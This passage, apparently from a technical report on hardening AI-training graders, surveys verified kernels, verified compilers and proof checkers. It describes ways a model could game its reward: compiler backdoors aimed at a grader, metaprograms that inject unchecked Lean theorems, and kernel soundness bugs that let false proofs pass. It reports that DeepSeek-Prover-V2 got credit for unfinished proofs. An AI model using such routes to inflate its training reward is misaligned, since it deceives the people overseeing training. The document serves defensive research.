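| Arm, 64-bit | yes | no | yes | yes, since August 2026 |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| x86, 64-bit | yes | no | no | no |

The last row matters for AI training because many servers use x86 processors. On x86, seL4 has a proof that its C code follows the specification, but no completed proof that following the specification keeps one program from changing another's data. Moving the proofs to a new processor takes time. On RISC-V, the proof that the C code is correct came in June 2020, and the proof of confidentiality came in December 2021 (Heiser, 2022, *The seL4 Report*).

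A newer version of seL4 can limit how much processor time each program uses, which could stop a submission from taking the time the grader needs. Proofcraft completed the correctness proof for this version's C code on RISC-V in June 2026 and is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm.

All of these proofs apply to a single processor core. Researchers are working on a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the project to finish in the third quarter of 2028. However, verification on several cores is possible. In 2021, Columbia Engineering announced a security proof for SeKVM, a multiprocessor hypervisor (a program that divides one computer into several virtual machines).

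### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation publishes a list of the proofs' assumptions. The table compares it with the position in 2009.

| Assumption | Position now |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly | No longer needed where the machine-code proof applies |
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly are correct, with a similar amount on other processors | Still assumed; people have reviewed the code |
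| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | Still assumed; the team once verified the design of an earlier version |
| seL4 manages the processor's caches and its store of address translations correctly | Still assumed |
| seL4's own memory behaves in the standard way while it runs | Partly proved; people had to identify the necessary conditions themselves |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | Still assumed |
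| Devices that access memory directly are absent or behave properly | Still assumed |
| Information leaks only through channels in the model (confidentiality only) | Known to be false for timing |

The proofs also depend on higher-order logic being consistent and on Isabelle having checked them correctly. The Foundation considers faults in the listed assumptions much more likely than a fault in either of these. Sison (2026) describes continuing work to add protection against timing leaks to the existing proofs.

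The compiler was by far the largest piece of software on the 2009 list, at hundreds of thousands of lines, so removing it was a major gain. But some remaining assumptions have failed in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* reports fixing a flaw on 32-bit Arm, where a missing check in cache maintenance could crash the system. The flaw also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance is correct.

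### Faults and attacks since 2009

The Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, since the proof was completed in 2009. Over the same period, people have found defects in unverified versions, including the ordinary multicore one, and in every class of unverified code within the verified versions. The Foundation has a stake in this record, but its release notes support the contrast by listing the flaws outside the proofs.

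In autumn 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced version 17.0.0, which fixed several security problems after an audit of code that the proofs do not cover. The Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of them. As in the earlier cases, the flaws lay outside the proofs. Someone attacking a grader would therefore do better to study the assumptions behind the proofs than the verified code.

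The best-known public attack exercise took place in 2021 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited participants to "steal this drone". Heiser reports that nobody compromised the seL4-based system. This result is weaker evidence than the defect record, because Heiser doesn't say how many people tried, how long they had or what access they started with. Anderson's objection to penetration testing also applies.

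### Amazon's isolation engine

For most of its history, verification at this level has been used for specialised systems such as drones and, more recently, cars, but Amazon has now applied it to cloud servers. Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor has kept customers' virtual machines apart since 2017, but its developers didn't design it for verification, and it also contains device drivers and business logic. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how the company moved the critical checks into a much smaller program, the Nitro Isolation Engine.

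The old hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it can no longer access them directly. It must send the engine a request for any operation that touches a customer's machine, and the engine checks each request before carrying it out. This design is close to Anderson's reference monitor. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi describes the engine as the only component that mediates access to customer data. A reward pipeline could be divided the same way, with a large program that schedules the grading jobs and a small one that controls access to the tests and scores.

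Amazon's developers wrote the engine in a subset of the programming language Rust that excludes features that make proofs difficult. For each operation, they specified what must be true before it and what will be true after it. For example, if a virtual processor that is already running sends a request to be switched on, the engine must return the error "AlreadyOn" and change nothing else. The proof also shows that each verified operation finishes without a runtime error.

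For confidentiality, the team used a property called noninterference, which requires that two states an observer cannot tell apart remain so after every step. For example, suppose two machines each have a public and a private register (a small storage cell). The public registers hold the same value and the private ones differ, so an observer who sees only the public registers cannot tell the machines apart. A program that sets the public register to 1 only if the private register has a certain value would violate noninterference, because the public registers may differ after both machines run it, and the observer would then learn something about the private ones. The engine's version of the property makes exceptions for information that the engine deliberately releases.

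Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reported about 260,000 lines of Isabelle models and proofs in December 2025, and Amazon Science reported 330,000 in June 2026. The engine became generally available that month on servers with Amazon's 192-core Graviton5 processor (InfoQ, 2026). Mulligan also says the team used two other tools, Iris and Verus, to verify the locks that coordinate work between cores.

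Amazon calls this the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud, but the proof doesn't yet cover the entire engine. According to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the verification, it covers the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility operations and part of the error handling. They plan to add the management of attached devices and the virtual interrupt controller. The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler is correct. On some processors, seL4's proofs no longer assume a correct compiler. Anyone can inspect seL4's code and proofs, but Amazon had only announced, in June 2026, that it planned to give third parties access to its own.

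### What isolation does for a grader

A verified operating-system kernel or hypervisor can keep the grader apart from the code it grades, but its proof does not cover the grader. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns seL4 users against a similar mistake: assuming that a system built on a verified version of seL4 automatically enforces isolation. Isolation also depends on the system's design and how it starts up.

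If the tests for the calendar task accept a function that merges bookings incorrectly, seL4 will protect the resulting wrong score as reliably as it would a correct one. The most common flaw that Zarov and colleagues fixed was feedback that revealed reference answers or hidden tests. Isolation would not have stopped this, because the environment sent the feedback to the model through a permitted channel.

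Isolation would help more with failures like the runtime sandbox that never started in their project. For some configurations, seL4 comes with a verified start-up program that reads a description of access rights and sets up the system to match. The description can still be wrong, but it is much shorter than the software it governs.

Submitted code often needs a full operating system such as Linux. seL4 can run Linux inside a virtual machine, and a fault there cannot break the isolation of other programs. But if the grader also needs Linux, its copy becomes part of the trusted computing base. A small grader that runs directly on seL4 would avoid this. Heiser describes a similar approach in LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 in which most components have fewer than 500 lines. Early trials suggest that automatic tools can verify such components one at a time, because seL4 enforces the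 boundaries between them.

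## What do verified compilers remove from the trusted code?

A proof about a grader usually concerns its source code, but the processor runs machine code that a compiler produces from that source. If the compiler has a bug, a grader with a correct proof can still award wrong scores. Suppose the calendar grader should award a 1 only if no test fails. If the compiler dropped this condition, the grader would give every answer a 1, and someone would soon notice that the model had stopped learning. A compiler that mistranslated only the comparison of times near midnight would do more harm, because a few wrong functions would pass and GRPO would reinforce them.

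Programs also depend on supporting code that their proofs don't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes feeding random inputs to an implementation of the compression library zlib that had a correctness proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The inputs exposed a buffer overflow (an access beyond the end of a block of memory) in Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs while they run.

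### Thompson's "trusting trust" argument

A mistranslation can also be deliberate. Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how to plant one that doesn't appear in any source code. Developers write the C compiler in C, so they compile each new version with the previous one. A compiler can therefore contain information that its source code lacks.

Thompson's harmless example is the symbol \v, which stands for a vertical tab. Thompson first wrote the tab's character code, 11, into the compiler's source, then compiled and installed it. The source could then define \v as \v, because the installed compiler already translated it to 11. After that change, the number remained only in the binary, the compiled file that runs.

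Thompson then made the compiler recognise the source of Unix's login program and add a second password to it. A second change made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler. After installing this version, Thompson could delete both changes from the source, and every compiler built afterwards would still contain them.

In a reward pipeline, a compiler backdoor like Thompson's could target the grader instead of the login program. Reviewers could read all the source code of the grader and the compiler without finding anything wrong. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and extended the warning to assemblers, loaders and processor microcode.

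*Ken Thompson* (2016), a blog post about the lecture, cites two real attacks on programming tools, Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015. Both put unwanted code into the programs developers built, but unlike Thompson's attack, neither hid inside the compiler itself.

### Comparing a compiler with its source

David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a way to detect such a change. It uses an independent compiler, T, to check a suspect compiler, A, that was built from its own source code:

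- Compile A's source with T. The result, X, should behave like A, although its bytes differ because T generates different machine code.
- Compile A's source again, this time with X, to get Y.
- Compare Y with A, byte for byte.

If A is a faithful translation of its source, X and A produce the same output from the same input, so Y is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes, Y lacks them and the files differ. The method requires a compiler that gives the same output every time, and it fails if T contains the same hidden changes. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source.

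Reproducible builds extend the comparison to ordinary programs. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source, tools and instructions gets an identical file. Developers achieve this by removing whatever varies between machines, such as timestamps and file paths. Several organisations could then build the same grader and compare the files, which would expose a compromised build machine. But if they all used the same compromised compiler, they would all get the same compromised grader.

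Another approach is to avoid starting from a large compiler binary. In 2023, GNU Guix developers announced that they could build the software distribution's packages starting from a 357-byte program, small enough for people to check by hand. It does little more than turn typed digits into bytes. The build uses it to make a simple assembler, then a basic C compiler, and eventually GCC, the standard GNU compiler. It still needs an existing operating-system kernel and a ready-made program to run the build steps.

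All of these methods address a compiler that differs from its source. They don't find honest bugs in that source.

### CompCert and random testing

Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation doesn't change what a program does. Leroy calls this property semantic preservation. In simplified form:

if compile(S) = M and S has no undefined behaviour, then behaviours(M) ⊆ behaviours(S)

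S is the source program and M is the assembly code it compiles to. A behaviour is the program's inputs and outputs and whether it finishes. The compiled program may have fewer possible behaviours than the source because C leaves some choices, such as the order of certain operations, to the compiler. Undefined behaviour means operations for which C prescribes no result, such as reading past the end of an array. CompCert's theorem guarantees nothing about a grader that performs such an operation, so it is most useful for source code that already has its own proof.

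CompCert translates a program in many small passes. Its developers proved most of them by simulation, the technique that Klein and colleagues used for seL4. Several things lay outside the proof:

- Part of the front end, which reads the C text and converts it into the first formally defined language.
- The assembler and linker, which turn assembly code into a finished binary.
- The tools that built CompCert itself. Its developers wrote it in the proof assistant Coq, converted it to the programming language OCaml and compiled it with the ordinary OCaml compiler.
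- The accuracy of the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions.

Kumar, Mullen and colleagues add in *Software Verification with ITPs Should Use Binary Code Extraction to Reduce the TCB* (2018) that CompCert's definitions assume unlimited memory. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a crash when memory runs out.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested how much the proof achieved. Their tool Csmith generates random C programs that are free of undefined behaviour and print a checksum of their variables. They compiled each program with several compilers or settings and compared the checksums. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

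Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. In one experiment, they ran a million random programs through successive versions of GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

CompCert was among the 11, but Yang and colleagues found none of the errors in its middle passes that they had found in all the other compilers. Six wrong-code bugs were in its unverified front end, and partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's implicit conversions between number types. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCertPro­duced code that the assembler rejected. About six years of processor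 time spent testing the development version of early 2011 found no wrong-code bugs.

These counts don't describe today's compilers, and CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC, so it has fewer places for bugs to occur. But CompCert's bugs lay outside its proofs, as did the known defects in seL4.

### CakeML, a compiler that compiles itself

CompCert's developers proved its algorithm correct but relied on unverified tools to build the working compiler. CakeML's developers removed most of that dependence. Their language is based on Standard ML, and they verified its compiler in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. According to CakeML's website, the proofs cover the parser and type checker as well as the later stages. The current version passes programs through eight intermediate languages and produces machine code for six processor architectures. Tan, Myreen and colleagues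 (2019) explain in *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* that each intermediate language removes some high-level features, so the proof of each pass can use a suitable level of detail.

Kumar, Mullen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a program that counts how often each word occurs in a file. A grader that compares an answer with an answer key would be a similar program. They first specified what a correct output is, then wrote the program as a mathematical function in HOL4 and proved that it meets the specification. This took about 100 lines. A translator turned the function into CakeML code and produced a proof that the two agree. They then added and verified a few lines that read the file and print the result. Finally, they ran the compiler inside HOL4, so each step of compilation was a logical inference.

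The result is a theorem about specific bytes of machine code. When a processor that matches the formal model runs those bytes, it either prints the correct word counts or stops early because it has run out of memory. A grading system must handle an early stop explicitly and not record it as a 0.

CakeML's developers used the same method to compile the compiler:

- The compiler is a function in HOL4, so the translator can turn it into a CakeML program and prove the two equivalent.
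- HOL4 evaluates the compiler function on that program. This gives the compiler's machine code and a theorem that the code is the compiler's own output.
- The compiler's correctness theorem applies to this output, so the machine code provably implements the compiler.

This takes a lot of computation because HOL4 justifies every step. *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (2025) reports a method that runs the later stages of the compiler inside HOL4 about ten times faster.

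Building a new CakeML binary does not require an earlier one, so a change like Thompson's cannot pass directly from an old binary to a new one. It could still enter through the proof assistant, HOL4, which runs on an unverified compiler, Poly/ML. A malicious change to Poly/ML could in principle make HOL4 accept a false theorem about CakeML. Kumar, Mullen and colleagues point out that people can export HOL4's proofs and check them with other software, although they had not done this for their example. Such a check would serve much the same purpose as Wheeler's second compiler.

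### Candle, a verified judge of proofs

When a model trains on formal mathematics, the grader is a proof checker, and a soundness bug can produce false positives by letting the checker accept a proof of a false statement. Candle is the most complete published example of a proof checker verified from its logic down to its machine code. It is a version of HOL Light, an established proof assistant, that runs on CakeML.

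HOL Light has a proof kernel, a small core that decides whether to accept a proof. Only the kernel can create the values that represent proved statements. Users can write programs of any length to search for proofs, but those programs must call the kernel for each logical step. This protection depends on the underlying programming language. In a16z crypto's *Reading a machine theorem*, developers using ordinary HOL Light list the OCaml runtime among the things they still trust.

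*HOL with Definitions*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, proves that the rules of HOL Light's proof kernel lead only to true statements, and verifies a CakeML version of the kernel. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) describes how this result was extended to the whole Candle theorem prover. The researchers first proved that programs built on the kernel cannot forge theorems if they avoid a few forbidden operations. They then built an interactive system that rejects user code containing those operations, compiles the rest with CakeML and runs it. Finally, they used CakeML's compiler theorem to transfer the result to the machine code, which took only a few more lines of proof.

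*Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025) summarises its final theorem as a guarantee that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The guarantee is limited to exported facts because a user's program can print any text, including text that looks like a theorem. Candle therefore sends theorems, along with the definitions they depend on, through a separate channel that only the proof kernel controls.

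According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, this channel prints by default to the same standard output as ordinary text. Anyone who used Candle as a grader would need to redirect the channel so that other software could not mistake printed text for a theorem. They would also need to check that the exported theorem is the one the task required, with the intended definitions. Candle's proof covers neither step.

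A simpler program that Abrahamsson verified may suit training better. It reads a finished proof from a file, checks it with the same proof kernel and never runs code supplied by the user. On four proof files, it took on average 4.7 times as long as an unverified checker built with MLton, a compiler that produces fast code, and 1.7 times as long as that checker built with Poly/ML. The largest file, with about 2.1 million proof commands, took 12 seconds. The verified checker spent about half its time reading and writing data, so better input and output code could narrow the gap. A model may take much longer than this to write a proof, and the delay would then matter little.

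Candle still depends on several unverified things, most of which Kumar, Mullen and colleagues list for CakeML programs in general:

- **The proof assistant.** HOL4 has a proof kernel of about 4,000 lines, which runs on Poly/ML, an operating system and a processor.
- **The definitions.** People must judge whether the formal descriptions of higher-order logic and of the processor are accurate.
- **The consistency of the logic.** By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, higher-order logic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues therefore assume that a suitable universe of sets exists.
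- **The path into memory.** A short program writes the verified bytes to a file, and a linker and loader prepare them to run.
- **Input and output.** A small amount of C code connects the program to the operating system, and an ordinary C compiler translates it.
- **The machine.** The processor must match its model, and the operating system must not let other programs interfere.

Most of this trusted code is in the operating system. Running the checker directly on seL4 would remove much of it, but someone would have to write code to connect the two and prove that they work together correctly.

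### Verifying the compiler or checking its output

The seL4 team kept an ordinary compiler, GCC, and compared its output with the C code using a tool based on a method called translation validation. The tool converts both versions into graphs of simple operations and matches up the corresponding parts. It then uses automatic provers to check whether any input could make their results differ. For a loop, the tool must also find a relationship between the two versions that holds on every pass, since the provers cannot try every possible number of repetitions.

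The main advantage of checking the compiler's output is that developers can use an unverified compiler. They must repeat the check after each build, and it can fail even when the compiler was right, because the tool may not find a proof. According to seL4's explanation of its proofs, the check works with moderate compiler optimisation. It combines four tools, SONOLAR, Z3, Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, which adds to what people must trust.

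By contrast, a verified compiler takes years to prove correct, but the proof then covers every program the compiler accepts. Developers are limited to that compiler's language and optimisations, and changing the compiler may require new proof work. Either method could work for a grader of a few thousand lines that seldom changes.

To allocate the processor's registers, CompCert uses an unverified program to propose an assignment and a verified checker to reject it if it is wrong. The developers can improve the unverified program without redoing the proof, because an error in it can make a compilation fail but cannot produce wrong code. The same division could help a reward pipeline wherever an answer is hard to find but easy to check.

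### Python, graphics processors and numerical libraries

Developers could already write an answer-key grader or a proof checker in CakeML, or in C and compile it with CompCert, but they have no such option for most of the training software. The publications that CakeML's developers list up to 2026 include verified compilers for Scheme, a Haskell-like language and Dafny, a language designed for verification, but none covers Python or graphics processors. There also appears to be no comparable end-to-end proof elsewhere for the Python implementations, graphics-processor compilers and numerical libraries that AI training uses.

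How much this matters depends on the task. A program that compares a mathematical answer with a key needs none of this software. But if the calendar function is written in Python, the Python interpreter helps determine whether the tests pass, and a verified grader could correctly record a result that the interpreter got wrong. A reward model or language-model judge usually runs on graphics processors, so their compilers and libraries are part of the reward's trusted computing base. The weight updates depend on these compilers and libraries whatever the task.

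Numerical code also makes the theorem harder to state. Computers round most fractions, so the order of additions can change a result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Numerical libraries often reorder additions for speed. To prove that a compiler preserves the meaning of a training step, someone would first have to specify which of these slightly different results are acceptable. Published work on CakeML covers verified floating-point optimisation, but not for graphics processors.

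Some fast arithmetic code does have proofs. *Relational Hoare Logic* verifies routines from s2n-bignum, a library of large-integer arithmetic for cryptography. It proves that heavily optimised routines are equivalent to versions that are easier to verify, and it works directly on the assembly code, so the proofs do not depend on a compiler. However, integer arithmetic is exact, so the proofs did not have to specify how much rounding error to allow.

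## What happened when AI systems attacked small proof checkers?

A formal proof avoids the rounding problem because every step follows an exact rule. It also suits a small grader unusually well, because only the proof kernel's verdict counts. A model can find a proof by guessing, running a search program or writing millions of lines of intermediate results, and nobody has to trust any of that work. Lean's official kernel has about 5,000 lines of code, roughly half as many as seL4.

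In 2026, people used AI models to find soundness bugs in the Rocq proof assistant (formerly Coq), in Lean's official kernel, and in the two main independent checkers for Lean proofs. Lean's developers fixed the bugs in their kernel and now also supply two verified checkers. A grader that uses Lean still depends on the software around those checkers.

### What a kernel decides

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term (an expression) of that type. To check that a term t proves a statement P, written t : P, the kernel works out the type of t and tests whether that type equals P.

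Logicians write False for a statement that has no valid proof. Every other statement follows from it:

if t : False, then False.elim(t) : P for every P

A bug that lets the kernel accept a proof of False gives a model a "proof" of every theorem in its training set, whereas a weak test in a coding environment usually affects only one task.

*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026) lists three broad ways a checked proof can mislead. The formal statement may not be the intended one, which is a specification gap that no kernel can detect. The proof may have bypassed the kernel, or the kernel or the software around it may be defective. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 used bypasses and defects.

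### How Comparator separates a proof from its author's code

Lean files can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file. Mathematicians use them to add notation and automate routine steps, but a metaprogram can also write to the disk or change how Lean interprets the word "theorem". Compiling a submitted proof therefore means running the submitter's code. If that code shares a process with the kernel, it can add a theorem that the kernel hasn't checked.

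In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be written to deceive. They count unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and describe four levels of checking, each covering more than the one before.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted this proof, given everything the file imports |
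| List of axioms | Finds unfinished steps and extra assumptions anywhere in the proof |
| Replay of the compiled files through the kernel | Finds theorems that a metaprogram added without a check |
| Comparator with several kernels | Finds altered statements, keeps malicious code away from the check, and catches bugs that only some kernels have |

An earlier edition of the Lean Language Reference listed only proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions as cases that need Comparator. A later edition added "unaligned AI".

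The Lean FRO, the nonprofit organisation that develops Lean, built Comparator to judge proofs from untrusted sources. Its documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, sets out the procedure:

- The task's author writes a challenge file that contains the theorem's statement and a placeholder for the proof. The solver submits a solution file with the same statement and a real proof.
- Comparator builds both files in a sandbox that limits where their code can write.
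- An export program, also in a sandbox, writes out the resulting definitions, statements and proofs as data.
- Comparator checks that the theorem in the solution matches the one in the challenge, including every definition the statement uses.
- It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms (unproved assumptions), normally Lean's three standard ones.
- It gives the exported data to the kernel, which checks every proof again.

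The exported file contains nothing that can run. Comparator never loads the solution's compiled files, because a malformed one could corrupt the program that reads it. Lean maps such files directly into memory and follows the pointers in them.

The guarantee still holds only if the challenge file states the intended theorem, Comparator's own code is correct, and no single proof can exploit bugs in all the kernels. The sandbox must also be secure, which depends on Linux and the hardware. The recommended launch command works around a weakness in the sandbox program, but a full fix requires Linux 7.1. If the build ran inside a virtual machine on seL4, a proof could replace part of the assumption that the sandbox is secure, on processors where seL4's isolation theorems apply.

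Lean's logic must also be consistent. Earlier work had shown that it is consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent with the added assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large sets. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) showed that Lean and this extended set theory also prove exactly the same statements in the language of second-order arithmetic, which covers numbers and sets of numbers. An inconsistency in Lean's logic would therefore be a major discovery in mathematics, and errors in the program that implements the logic are far more likely.

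Some tasks ask the solver for a definition as well as a proof, for example to settle whether a conjecture is true. A solver could define the "answer" as the conjecture itself and prove the two equivalent in one step. Comparator would accept this, so its developers tell users to have a person or another program review every such definition.

### An unfinished proof that earned full marks

In the best-known failure of 2025, Lean accepted unfinished proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning with a proof checker as the grader. The bug was in Lean's front end, which translates source text into terms for the kernel to check. The front end could drop a theorem without reporting an error. The kernel then had nothing to reject, so the missing proof counted as a success.

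One of the accepted proofs was for the true statement that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. Nothing about the result looked suspicious, so someone had to read the proof to see that a step was missing.

Two unofficial tools could already detect such cases: SafeVerify, by a developer who uses the name GasStationManager, and a grading program by Rob Lewis. Rute (2025) asked Lean's developers for an official tool that would check both a theorem's axioms and its statement. The Lean FRO later developed Comparator, with feedback from the team behind AIMO, a series of AI mathematics competitions.

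Jason Rute also suggested using a fast checker during training and saving the rigorous one for published results and periodic tests. *AXLE* (2026) describes a fast checker of this kind. It assumes that every theorem reached Lean's environment through the kernel, so it misses theorems that a metaprogram added another way. Its developers intended it for cooperating users and recommend adding a strict checker for adversarial code. Rute's approach would stop developers from publishing a false theorem, but the model would still have trained on whatever the fast checker wrongly accepted between the periodic tests.

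Developers can also weaken the check deliberately to save time. The command native_decide lets a proof use the result of compiled code, which the kernel accepts as an axiom. This can be much faster than calculating in the kernel, but it makes Lean's compiler part of the trusted computing base. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) found that 11 published solutions by Kimina, another prover trained by reinforcement learning, used native_decide. The one example GasStationManager examined with OpenAI's o3 model only counted the members of a small set. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has recorded a separate axiom for each such calculation, so Comparator can reject the proof for using an unpermitted axiom.

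### The attacks of 2026

In March 2026, a researcher used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to attack several proof checkers, producing seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Nanoda is an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean itself so that people could prove theorems about the checker, and he had proved parts of it correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reported that it could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and took 20% to 50% longer than the official C++ kernel.

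The official kernel initially had a clean result, but in July Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator. Lean's developers released the fix on 22 July.

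Three days later, Ramana Kumar, a co-author of both Candle and REALab, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, a number always reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. Kumar's file had no marked gaps, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, traces the error to the kernel's handling of nested data types, where it failed to type-check certain arguments. The kernel now checks them. Unlike the bug that Hulin found, this one survived the export, so it also worked against Comparator, as the developers warned in *Lean 4.32.2*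 (Lean Language Reference, 2026).

VulnCheck's security advisory, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, rates the flaw as medium severity (6.8). The score assumes that an attacker needs someone to process the file on their own machine. A training pipeline that uses Lean as its grader processes every answer automatically, so the rating understates the risk in that setting.

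The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes fixes for three further soundness bugs and one possible one. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three ways to prove False, which the company's internal models had helped find. Fixes for these three appeared on 21 August in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), and again in the notes for version 4.34.0 in September. Counting each bug once gives eight definite soundness bugs.

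| First fixed in | Where the bug was | Fix | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | Opaque definitions | Reject stray variables | Comparator unaffected |
| 4.32.2 | Nested data types | Check all the arguments | Comparator affected; lean4lean had the same bug, nanoda did not |
| 4.33.0 | Module system | Correct the module handling | Comparator unaffected |
| 4.33.0 | Levels that separate statements from data | Recognise more forms of the same level | Comparator affected unless it also used another checker |
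| 4.33.0 | Internal names for nested types | Reject clashing names | Comparator unaffected |
| 4.33.1 | Stored results of equality tests | Store a separate answer for each pair | Nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| 4.33.1 | Test for whether a term is a statement | Reject terms whose type is unclear | Nanoda had the same bug; lean4lean probably did not |
| 4.33.1 | Reference counting in the runtime | Freeze an object when its counter overflows | Kernels not built on Lean's runtime unaffected |

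These fixes appeared within about a month, in a kernel where people had found very few soundness bugs over many years. Separating the proof from the submitter's code, as Comparator does, was enough to stop three of the eight.

The reference counting bug was in Lean's runtime, not in the kernel's logic. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can reuse the object's memory when nothing refers to it any more. If the counter overflows, the runtime can reuse the memory of an object that the kernel still needs. A proof about the kernel's source code would not have prevented this. The buffer overflow that affected the verified zlib library was also in the runtime.

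Lean's developers also added defences that don't correspond to a known attack. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the kernel now checks the rules it generates for data types, which it previously accepted without checking. It also limits the size of numbers to 128 MB. The build requires a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large integers, because bugs in older versions could cause unsound results.

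The security company Trail of Bits found a bug in a string function of Lean's runtime while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a tiny "proof" of the theorem with Lean's check marks beside it, but states that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel. It therefore doesn't belong in the count. A grader that relied on the same signal as the check marks could still have given credit for the "proof". Lean 4.34.0 contains the fix.

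### Did the independent checkers help?

The usual advice is to check an important proof with more than one kernel, on the assumption that two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. The bugs of 2026 give this assumption mixed support.

Nanoda rejected both exploits of the stored equality tests, so a grader that required its agreement would not have rewarded them. But it accepted the false proof that used the faulty test for statements, because it had the same error. Lean4lean shared the bug with nested data types because Carneiro had ported that part from the official kernel. For the memory bug, the checker's runtime mattered. Lean4lean runs on Lean's own runtime, so it is less independent than nanoda in that respect.

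The most instructive case, the Collatz file, exploited unrelated errors in both checkers. Nanoda checked the arguments that the official kernel skipped, but the version Kumar used mishandled references to the fields of a data structure. Jeremy Chen had reported that error, and Bailey had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. In Kumar's file, the part that the official kernel skipped contained something the old nanoda accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

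If two checkers each accept a random wrong proof once in a thousand cases, independently of each other, both will accept it once in a million. This calculation holds only for accidental errors, because an attacker or a model under training pressure doesn't pick wrong proofs at random. If each checker has one bug and a single proof can exploit both, a search can find that proof, and GRPO will reinforce it once it earns a reward. A second checker still makes the search harder, since the model gets no reward for exploiting only one of them.

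De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep every checker up to date. Lean's developers have since added more checkers to the standard installation.

### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, draws a different lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026). Isabelle and HOL Light follow a design by Robin Milner in which only the kernel can create theorems, so they don't need to store complete proofs for later checking. Paulson argues that systems that do store them, such as Lean, seem to be the ones that have to put complicated features into the kernel. Storing proofs also takes a lot of memory. It lets users check the proofs independently, but Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that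 a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

That was on 30 July. Three weeks later, Lean's developers reported that nanoda had rejected the two exploits of the stored equality tests. These were deliberate attacks, not results anyone had believed, so they count against only the narrow claim that such detection never happens.

Paulson's point about complexity has better support. At least two of the eight bugs were in the kernel's code for nested data types, a feature that the kernel could in principle translate into simpler ones. But Milner's design doesn't rule out soundness bugs, and Paulson notes that people have found them in Isabelle too. The number of lines is also a poor measure of the difference, since HOL4's kernel, at about 4,000 lines, is not much shorter than Lean's.

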